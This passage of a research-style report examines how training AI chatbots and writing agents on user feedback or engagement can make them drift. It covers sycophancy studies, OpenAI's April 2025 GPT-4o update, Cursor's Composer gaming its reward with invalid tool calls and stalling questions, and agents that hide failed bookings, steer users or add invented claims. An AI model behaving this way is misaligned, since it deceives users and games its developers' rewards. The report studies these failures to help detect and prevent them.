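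| Therapy-style talk, all exploitable, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. The last row is more worrying. With standard safety examples mixed into every round of training, the chatbot scored well below the original model, but in therapy-style talk it was about as harmful as it was without them. Safety examples did little in the other settings either, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

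Filtering worked somewhat better. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including ones that gave the filter a detailed set of principles, used a five-point harm scale, or kept the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

With filtering, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned a different deception, which was to steer users away from booking at all. One user wanted a film festival pass but wondered whether subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested watching a trailer first, without mentioning the failure. A user might discover a false booking on arrival, but would probably never find out about this second kind of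 deception.

The filter had trouble detecting subtle steering in the booking and advice settings. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to produce such answers from the borderline examples that remained. The covariance rule from earlier may explain this. Deleting the most extreme answers doesn't change the direction of training if the slightly more encouraging answers among the rest still get higher ratings.

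Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not help reviewers much in detecting manipulation. When the researchers gave trained models a private scratchpad, the models mostly justified the harmful answer as good for the user instead of admitting to manipulation.

These experiments can't show how often such behaviour would arise with real people. The booking tool always failed, the risky actions always led to a good experience, and a language model supplied every rating. The researchers also chose settings where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. They argue that the behaviour could still arise in practice if only a small group of real users rewarded harmful answers and some clue identified them.

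There is some evidence that such users exist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the chatbot validated what the user already believed. In some, it confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. Conversations flagged for this and related risks received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline, and a preference model (another name for a reward model) did not reliably discourage such answers.

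The overall rate of severe cases is far below 2%, but they are concentrated in certain topics. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of this kind, compared with under 1% for software development. A thumbs-up shows only what a user approved of at the time, and some users later expressed regret. The study also does not show that training on those ratings would produce more such conversations.

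### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

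OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

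Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, if the primary reward subtracts 0.3 points for a certain amount of flattery and each of three changes adds back 0.12, any one change leaves a net penalty of 0.18 points, but all three together produce a net reward of 0.06. Testing the changes one at a time would not show that flattery is rewarded when they are combined.

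OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

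OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly on users' ratings should do well on a test that counts those ratings, whether it has become more useful or more flattering.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates. It planned early trials with volunteers for some releases.

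OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, although this case is often cited as proof that training on thumbs-up ratings makes chatbots sycophantic. It published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, and no measurements of how much sycophancy rose. Memory might also have contributed. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. The account is better evidence about the release process, in which the only warning came from human testers and the company had no agreed way to act on it.

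### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

A chatbot's sycophancy counts as drift only if it grows from one version to the next. The chatbot may have been sycophantic before anyone rated its answers, and researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy comes from preference training.

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance rule to answers that agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer receives g more reward than every correcting one, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(g/b), where b is again the strength of the penalty. With g = 0.25 and b = 0.5, a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 29% of the time after training, and one that agreed 1% of the time would agree 1.6% of the time. Training therefore adds fewer percentage points of sycophancy to a model that already corrects the user almost every time.

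To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then sampled several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from a larger sample made the selected answers more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. The same reward can thus make a chatbot more honest about most mistakes but more sycophantic about a large minority, so an average across all questions can hide the increase in sycophancy.

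Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy arises before preference training. They studied three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage: a base model trained to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version trained on preferences, and the final release. They ran three tests on each model, which gave nine comparisons. After fine-tuning on examples, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

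One of the larger increases came even later, between preference training and the final release, when OLMo 3's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The intervening stage rewarded answers that a program could check, so it isn't obvious why agreement rose. A developer who tested for sycophancy right after preference training would have missed the increase.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, resolve part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already leaned toward an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and leaned further if that person was a professor. But base models largely kept their correct answers when the user simply objected, "I don't think that's right.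 Are you sure?" Every model with later training dropped correct answers after an objection more often than its base model did.

The form of the objection probably matters too. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the user gave increasingly elaborate arguments, ending with citations, and the base models often changed their answers. Yao and colleagues also show that the share of changed answers can be misleading. A model changes its answer when the effect of the user's claim is larger than the margin by which the model favored its original answer. Later training increases that margin, so a model can change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

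None of these studies trained a chatbot repeatedly on live users' reactions, but they show that a model may already be sycophantic before feedback training, so a developer can't blame feedback for all the sycophancy it finds. The developer needs to run the same tests before and after each training stage, with separate scores for accepting a claim in the question and for backing down when the user objects.

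If a reward favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from it whenever the chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. In the simplest case, a penalty equal to g cancels the effect exactly. Agreement is hard to recognise in practice, because a chatbot can endorse a belief by what it leaves out, and one trained against an imperfect detector may learn to do so. The researchers proved that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in training.

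### Audiences that want different answers

Feedback can also make versions of the same chatbot disagree with each other. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on synthetic audiences split 90 to 10 between the parties, the versions disagreed on 12% of unseen divisive questions for Mistral, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model tested, and 41% for Qwen. The result depended heavily on how hard the researchers trained the models. With gentler training, versions of the two smaller models disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

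Sharing feedback between the copies reduced the gap. The researchers gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each row comes from a single run on a very small model. The researchers also chose the 90/10 split to make any effect easy to see, so the percentages don't estimate what happens between commercial chatbots. In a related experiment with 1,884 Americans, however, audiences did sort somewhat by party, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude.

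Pooling can't correct a preference that all audiences share. If Democrats and Republicans both reward flattery, the pooled feedback will too. Pooling also works less well when the data include users' identities. Mistral learned to answer according to party labels from balanced feedback that was, in effect, pooled feedback with the labels left in. Someone also has to decide whose opinions the pool represents, which Törnberg and colleagues regard as a political choice.

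### Live feedback every five hours

Some developers now train continually on live feedback. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, updates its Composer model from users' responses as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Each new version must pass a set of coding tests before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

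Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

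Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulated test, so every such trick becomes a bug report. That is reasonable for code, since users delete code that doesn't run, but it is a poor guide to personal advice. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the tricks made users happier, so nobody would have reported them. Even at Cursor, monitoring rather than user reports exposed the second problem.

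### From signals to a release decision

The evidence supports deciding separately for each type of feedback whether to train on it, starting with whether users can tell a good outcome from a bad one when they give that feedback. The table is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Signal | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| Outcomes checked later, such as code still in use or a booking that exists | May form part of the reward |
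| Thumbs-down | Send to reviewers, and train on the faults they confirm |
| Thumbs-up or hearts on practical and factual questions | A small weight, if the checks below succeed |
| Thumbs-up or hearts on health, relationships, politics or users' beliefs about themselves | Measurement only |
| Time spent and return visits | Measurement only, since they can rise with dependence as well as usefulness |

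Before training the chatbot on approved feedback, the developer should pool the feedback across audiences, limit how many examples each user can contribute, and remove profiles and identity labels. This makes it harder for the chatbot to target particular users, though their own messages may still reveal who they are.

The developer can do the next check without training a model. For a few hundred questions in which the user is mistaken, it can generate agreeing and correcting answers, as Shapira and colleagues did, and score them with the complete reward. The complete reward is needed because the thumbs signal may be safe only while another signal outweighs it. If agreeing answers score higher on average for any topic or type of user, the developer should keep feedback on that topic or from those users out of training until it has changed the reward.

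To set the weight on user feedback, the developer needs otherwise identical versions of the chatbot trained with different amounts of it, including none. Han and colleagues tried three weights on hearts while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
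| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The lower weight gained about a third as many extra hearts, with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. The safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes at 0.1 and considered that version a healthy balance. But more than half of the total increase in "bye" had already occurred at that weight, so a small weight doesn't guarantee a small side effect. A developer should decide in advance how much change in agreement, flattery and other side effects it will accept, then use the largest weight that stays within those limits. If even the smallest weight exceeds them, the developer should set the weight to zero. Han and colleagues also suggest a stricter design, in which hearts count only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness.

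The version chosen then needs tests aimed at the failures that ordinary benchmarks missed:

- The same message from users with different profiles, some of them vulnerable, to see whether the advice changes.
- Tasks in which a tool fails out of the user's sight, to see whether the chatbot admits it.
- Conversations several turns long, with memory switched on, in which the user objects to a correct answer.
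- Answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, read by people as well as by a judge model.

These tests should over-represent vulnerable users, because a random sample would contain too few of them to reveal a rare behaviour. The developer should compare the results with those of the version trained without user feedback, and repeat the tests after any later training and after combining the update with other changes.

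An A/B test comes last. Its results should be able to stop a release but should never be the only reason to approve one, because the test counts many of the same reactions that went into the reward. Testers who find the model's behaviour wrong should be able to delay the release until someone has measured what they noticed.

A developer without the staff to do all this can leave the weight at zero and still learn from its users. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the average score from Han and colleagues' reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

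## Testing agents that write for an audience

An agent that writes advertisements, campaign messages or social media posts is meant to get a response from its audience, so its operator has a strong reason to train it on that response. A chatbot, by contrast, can be useful even if its developer leaves users' ratings out of its training. Clicks and sales can be measured within hours, so an operator can update the agent every day. Unlike a ranker, the agent can also invent a claim that none of its rivals has made.

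These agents may also compete for the same readers. Suppose two agents write descriptions of similar phone cases, and buyers choose an embellished description over an accurate one 60% of the time. If only one agent embellishes, it wins 60% of the sales. If the other then does the same, each is back at 50%, but both descriptions now mislead buyers. An agent that returns to accuracy while the other keeps embellishing drops to 40%.

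### One round of training on simulated readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 training items per task, a model wrote two drafts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different personas, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader commented on the drafts and chose one.

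The researchers used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the draft that most readers preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the readers' comments.

Keeping the draft that most readers choose can strengthen a slight preference. If each of 20 readers independently preferred a sharper draft five times in nine, that draft would win the majority about 69% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The simulated readers all ran on one model, so their choices were probably not independent and the effect was probably smaller.

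On 1,024 new items per task, the readers mostly preferred the trained models' messages, by small margins. Qwen won 57.5% of social media comparisons against its original version after training with text feedback, and Llama won 56.3% of sales comparisons after rejection fine-tuning. The paper's abstract reports these results as gains of 7.5% in engagement and 6.3% in sales. It pairs each gain with a rise in harmful behaviour, but only the social media figures come from the same model and method. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

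The absolute rates, as percentages of messages, are easier to interpret.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
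| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The largest headline figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% but remained above Qwen's. El and Zou count ten cases, one for each combination of model and behaviour, and report that the behaviour increased in nine.

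Most of the individual increases could be due to chance. If the messages before and after training are treated as independent samples of 1,024 each, Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is about four standard errors with text feedback and three with rejection fine-tuning. No other increase in the table reaches two standard errors. The researchers ran their labeller three times on each set of messages, which measures how consistent the labels are but not how much the results would change if they retrained the models. Still, 18 of the 20 changes are increases, which would be surprising if training had no effect.

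The evidence that readers' preferences caused the increases is weaker. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of comparisons, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Training a model on its own drafts might cause such increases no matter which drafts the readers choose. A control with randomly chosen drafts would test this.

### What the labels measured

GPT-4o labelled the messages by answering a yes-or-no question, or probe, about each one. "Disinformation" meant any number or other quantitative claim that was not in the source, such as a post reporting 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. A correct figure from elsewhere would also count, but a false claim without a number would not. The populism probe tested for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people," so it measured style more than policy.

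El and Zou checked each probe by hand on ten positive and ten negative examples. Four of the five reached F1 scores of about 0.9. The probe for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten positive examples and scored 0.75.

Ten negative examples are far too few when the rates are this low. A false alarm rate of 0.9% could produce every flag on Qwen's original sales pitches, yet a labeller with that rate would usually label all ten negatives correctly. The usual correction for labelling errors would need many more human labels. Checking the 188.6% figure would take less work, because people could read all of the roughly 66 posts that the probe flagged before and after training.

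### Whether real audiences would have the same effect

The results depended partly on the simulated audience. In a second set of experiments, El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles that listed age, sex, education, income and whether the reader lived in a city. Training again raised win rates. Misrepresentation and populism rose with both methods and both models, but across all behaviours, only 13 of the 20 changes were increases, compared with 18 for the original audience. On average, election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

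The researchers also tested the sales pitches on people. In a survey with 38 valid respondents and 49 products, people preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated readers had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so they predicted people's overall preference well. The survey offers little evidence about deception, though, because the probe flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches, so about one of the 49 would be misleading. Most of the preference must have come from something else, perhaps style.

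Real readers may also punish falsehoods that simulated ones miss. In the published prompts, simulated social media readers see two posts but not the article behind them, so they have little chance of noticing an invented number. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check other sources or complain about a product.

The experiment covered a single round of training, so it can't show whether the changes would accumulate. Text feedback roughly tripled the odds that one of Qwen's posts contained an invented number. If every further round did the same, the rate would pass 30% after three rounds and 50% after four. If the effect happened only once, the rate would stay near 5%. Llama's rate would fall below 3% after three rounds if its change repeated. The two drafts in each contest came from the same model, so the experiment also didn't test what happens when competing agents adapt to what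 the others have learned.

### Agents that post to one another

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and examined what each did after its most upvoted post. They conclude that agents post more after that post. Among agents with the most karma (total approval from votes), about 60% of posts came after the most upvoted one. The share was steadily lower further down the karma ranking, reaching about 35% for agents in the middle.

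If an agent's most popular post came at a random point, the agent would on average write about half its posts afterwards. The 60% is modestly above that, and the 35% is below it. Agents that keep posting also have more chances to collect karma, which could explain why those with high karma posted more after their peaks.

Feng and colleagues also found that agents' posts resembled their self-descriptions less after their most upvoted post. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Across 9,214 agents, the average fell from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and it fell for 71% of agents. But the researchers didn't compare this with a split around a randomly chosen post, and agents were drifting from their descriptions anyway. Among those active for at least a week, the running average similarity for posts and comments fell from 0.509 on the first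 day to 0.476 on the seventh.

A craze for minting a crypto token could also have produced the change. Posts written to a fixed minting template made up 57% of all posts in the dataset, and 60% of those appeared on a single day, 9 February. If an agent happened to start minting after its most popular post, it would look as if the upvotes had caused it to abandon its persona. Even if upvotes did cause the change, that would show only that agents wrote less about their declared interests, not that they became more extreme.

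*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about feedback on Moltbook. It found that agents largely ignored feedback, and that changes in their writing seemed to come from their underlying model or initial prompt. This is consistent with *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes and that agents got no reward for taking part. Agents regularly fetched a checklist from the forum and followed it, but ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step on the checklist. So votes did not lead to updates for most agents, which makes Moltbook a poor test of an engagement reward.

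Moltbook provides evidence about what attracts other agents. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts drew many more replies than neutral or positive ones, but most replies were neutral, and there was little evidence that negativity spread from one day to the next. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that in scientific discussions, philosophical posts received 1.58 times as many upvotes, after accounting for the number of comments. An agent trained on those votes might drift toward philosophy sooner than toward anger.

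Chirper.ai, an older platform resembling X, gives each agent a memory of its past posts and actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. It found that 31% of agents had posted something toxic at least once, according to Perspective API. This is consistent with a low rate of toxic posts, because the agents averaged about 220 posts each. If toxic posts were spread at random among agents, one in 600 would be enough to reach 31%.

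Among the agents that had posted something toxic, 80% received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% received far more on their toxic ones. An engagement reward would therefore have pushed most of these agents toward milder posts and the rest toward toxic ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the 20% became more toxic over time.

Hashemi and Macy found that the similarity of posts by connected agents increased about sixfold over a year, even among agents that had started without a character description. This is consistent with agents influencing one another, but the study is observational, and shared topics could have the same effect. Agents that grow more alike also don't necessarily grow more extreme, since they could become milder together.

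### What the agent learned and what its operator chose

A person can make an agent's posts more extreme by rewriting its instructions, and to an outside observer this looks the same as learning. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how operators on Moltbook write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that agents' behaviour there depends mainly on such files and very little on social feedback. It also cites cases in which agents allowed to edit their own files drifted in personality and became hostile.

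People probably directed much of the activity that made Moltbook famous. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for human involvement in the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule posts at regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any moment. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human involvement, and the rest were unclear. None of six viral themes, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Irregular timing is indirect evidence, since a technical fault or an unusual schedule could also cause it.

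The mix of agents can change even if no individual agent does. Promotional posts rose from 13% of Moltbook's content in its first two days to 28% after a shutdown in early February. Li attributes the increase to operators with commercial interests, who were the quickest to reconnect their agents. The forum's owners could also change the totals. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, a redesign of the checklist in March halved daily posts.

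Neither platform paid agents for views, so neither provides evidence of how an automated account changes when its income depends on attention. The token craze on Moltbook filled the forum with near-identical minting messages, which suggests that money need not favour extreme content. X's revenue-sharing programme is closer to this case, but its removal of accounts for soliciting engagement doesn't show whether an automated account became more extreme while earning money. Answering that would require an archive of everything the account published, including deleted posts, along with its earnings and a dated record of its operator's edits.

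An operator with such records can separate its own influence from the agent's learning by recombining old and new parts. It gives the original and current instructions to both the original agent and the current one, including whatever each has stored in memory, then has all four combinations write about the same items. In an invented example, the shares of misleading posts might be:

| | Original weights and memory | Current weights and memory |
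|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 2% | 3% |
| Current instructions | 5% | 8% |

The new instructions alone add 3 percentage points, and learning alone adds 1. The other 2 points appear only when both are present. If the operator had rewritten the instructions after looking at sales figures, the audience would have influenced both changes. Restoring the old weights would then remove only part of the problem, and the operator's next edit could bring it back.

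### A test with repeated rounds

An operator can test whether an engagement reward makes a writing agent drift by training several copies from the same starting point and varying only the method for selecting their training drafts.

| Version | How the operator selects drafts | What the version helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The audience's choice | The total change under the intended reward |
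| Accurate but dull | The draft with the most correct facts and no embellishment | Whether training for accuracy avoids the errors, and how much engagement it costs |
| Coin flip | Chance | How much the agent changes just from training on its own drafts |
| Frozen | No training | Whether the audience or the labeller has changed |

Every item needs a list of facts the agent may use, and the labeller should check each claim in a message against that list, including claims without numbers. Invented products and events work best because the agent can't add true details from memory. Some items should have dull facts, so that the agent has something to gain by embellishing them. The operator should keep one set of items for testing and never train on it.

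In each of about ten rounds, the latest version of each agent writes new drafts, and the operator trains it on the selected ones. The agent should always work from the original facts, not its earlier posts, because errors from repeated rewriting could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the reward. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) found that facts drifted as agents with assigned personas repeatedly rewrote news, especially when the persona had a political or religious identity that matched the topic.

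The operator should first have each agent compete against its own drafts, as El and Zou did, and then run groups of four or more agents that compete for the same readers, with each agent learning from its own results. In half of these groups, agents should not be able to see their rivals' posts, because reading those posts could change an agent as easily as the reward could. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), agents instructed to persuade others moved them toward more extreme beliefs through conversation alone.

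At least two different models should play the readers, and some readers should see the facts so that an agent can benefit from being accurate. The reader profiles should include vulnerable people, whom an agent may learn to target. Simulated readers should also behave realistically, not just sound realistic. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) proposes testing whether simulated users respond to controlled changes, such as how much they have to read or how popular a post appears, in the ways that established theories predict. Real people should also compare messages from the first, middle and last rounds, with enough misleading ones included to show whether people prefer them.

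**Repeated runs.** Agents in the same run affect one another, so each run counts as one observation, however many messages it produces. If the reward makes no difference and each version is run five times, the chance that every engagement run ends with more false claims than every coin-flip run is 1 in 252. Training a model once took El and Zou one or two hours on a single GPU. If each round of training takes as long, running the three trained versions five times each for ten rounds would take 150 to 300 GPU-hours for one model and one task, plus the time to write and judge the drafts.

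After every round, the operator should record the share of test messages that contain a false claim, how often readers prefer the new version to the original, and how often a message with a false claim beats an accurate one about the same item. If the false messages win more than half of these last comparisons, readers are rewarding either the falsehood or something that accompanies it, such as a more vivid style. To distinguish the two, the operator can remove the false claim from a sample of the winning false messages and run the comparisons again.

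If false claims increase equally in the engagement and coin-flip versions, the training method is the cause, and a different reward may not help. If they increase only when agents can read their rivals' posts, the operator could try hiding those posts. If they keep increasing from round to round under the engagement reward, even when an agent works alone, the operator needs a different reward.

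## Choosing a reward other than engagement

If more extreme outputs get more engagement, the operator can replace the reward. A system can learn from what users say they want, satisfaction surveys, whether people keep coming back, approval by groups that usually disagree, or engagement minus a penalty for measured harm. These are all proxies too, and a system trained on one of them for many rounds will move toward whatever raises the score, including outputs that the measure wrongly scores highly.

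### Asking users what they want

The operator can ask a sample of users whether they want more posts like the one they just read, train a model to predict the answers, and rank by the prediction. The 2023 Twitter audit simulated a simple version. The researchers gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and built a feed from the ten highest. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed.

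Nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but no fewer on the other. A system trained on such answers could therefore learn to show readers the attacks on their opponents that they enjoy.

Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead favoured tied tweets without hostility toward the other party, the feed matched users' wishes just as well, contained much less divisive material and no longer reinforced echo chambers. But Twitter's own ranker had picked about half of the small pool of tweets, so a platform choosing from thousands of posts might get a different result.

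Some reactions reflect people's stated values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in their feeds, which were collected in autumn 2024. A language model labelled the values in each post. The average correlation with users' stated values was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for the values that the ranker amplified.

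The correlation between users' values and their likes and reposts ranged from 0.22 to 0.41, depending on the reaction and the user's party. For replies, it was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people reply to argue. Lowering the weight on replies, as X has since done, may therefore bring an engagement reward closer to users' values without surveying them. But the evidence on replies is limited, because Epstein and colleagues recorded only about 65 of them among 961 reactions.

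### Surveys and retention

A satisfaction survey covers a longer period than a question about one post. The Neely Social Media Index asks whether, in the past two weeks, people have had a meaningful connection with others on a platform, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. Nobody can trace a two-week impression to one post, so an operator who wants to train on the answers has to predict them from everything each user saw. The average score can also rise because unhappy users have left the platform or stopped answering.

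An operator can measure retention as the share of users still active after a set period, such as 90 days, but notifications, habit and emotional dependence can raise that share. The operator can also randomly assign groups of users to different rankings for months and compare them. This is enough to choose between a few rankings, but it doesn't give a score for a single post.

### Approval across opposed groups

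Ranking posts by their approval among people who usually disagree is often called *bridging*. A post that appeals to both sides is less likely to be an attack by one on the other. A simple version predicts each side's approval and scores the post by the lower prediction. X uses bridging in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts.

In the invented example below, a platform has predicted the engagement and approval for three posts on a scale from 0 to 1.

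| Post | Engagement | Approval, left | Approval, right | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to right-wing voters | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Report on an immigration vote | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Guide to a new tax form | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Using average approval instead would let a majority decide. If 90% of users leaned left, the insult would average 0.73, ahead of the guide at 0.71 and the report at 0.52.

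A platform that also wants engagement can mix the two scores, with a weight m on cross-group approval:

mixed score = (1 − m) × engagement + m × cross-group score

| m | Insult | Report | Guide | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (engagement only) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Insult, report, guide |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 | Report, insult, guide |
| 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.52 | Report, guide, insult |
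| 1 (cross-group only) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Guide, report, insult |

The insult loses first place when m, the weight on cross-group approval, passes 0.43, and it falls to last when m passes 0.5. Above 0.6, the tax guide also ranks higher than the report, so a heavy weight on cross-group approval can push down news that people need but dislike.

An author can regain the top position without removing the insult by adding a conciliatory opening. At m = 0.55, an opening that raises predicted approval on the right from 0.1 to 0.3 lifts the post's score to 0.57, ahead of the report. A post that insults a minority both groups dislike can rank highly without such an opening. If the platform counts real approvals instead of predicting them, people can also raise a post's score by opening accounts that pose as members of the other side.

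### Engagement minus measured harm

A harm penalty keeps engagement as the main reward:

score = engagement − c × harm

If a classifier gives the insult a harm score of 1 and the other posts 0, the insult drops below the report when c passes 0.3 and below the guide when c passes 0.6. The report stays ahead of the guide at every value of c, so the penalty changes less of the original ranking than cross-group approval does.

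The harm score can come from social science. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned existing measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking objective. But producers, or an agent that writes its own posts, can learn which hostile wording the classifier misses. They can also exploit the errors of a classifier for good qualities. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. Commenters rewarded by that score would have learned to write longer comments.

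### Five rankings over six months

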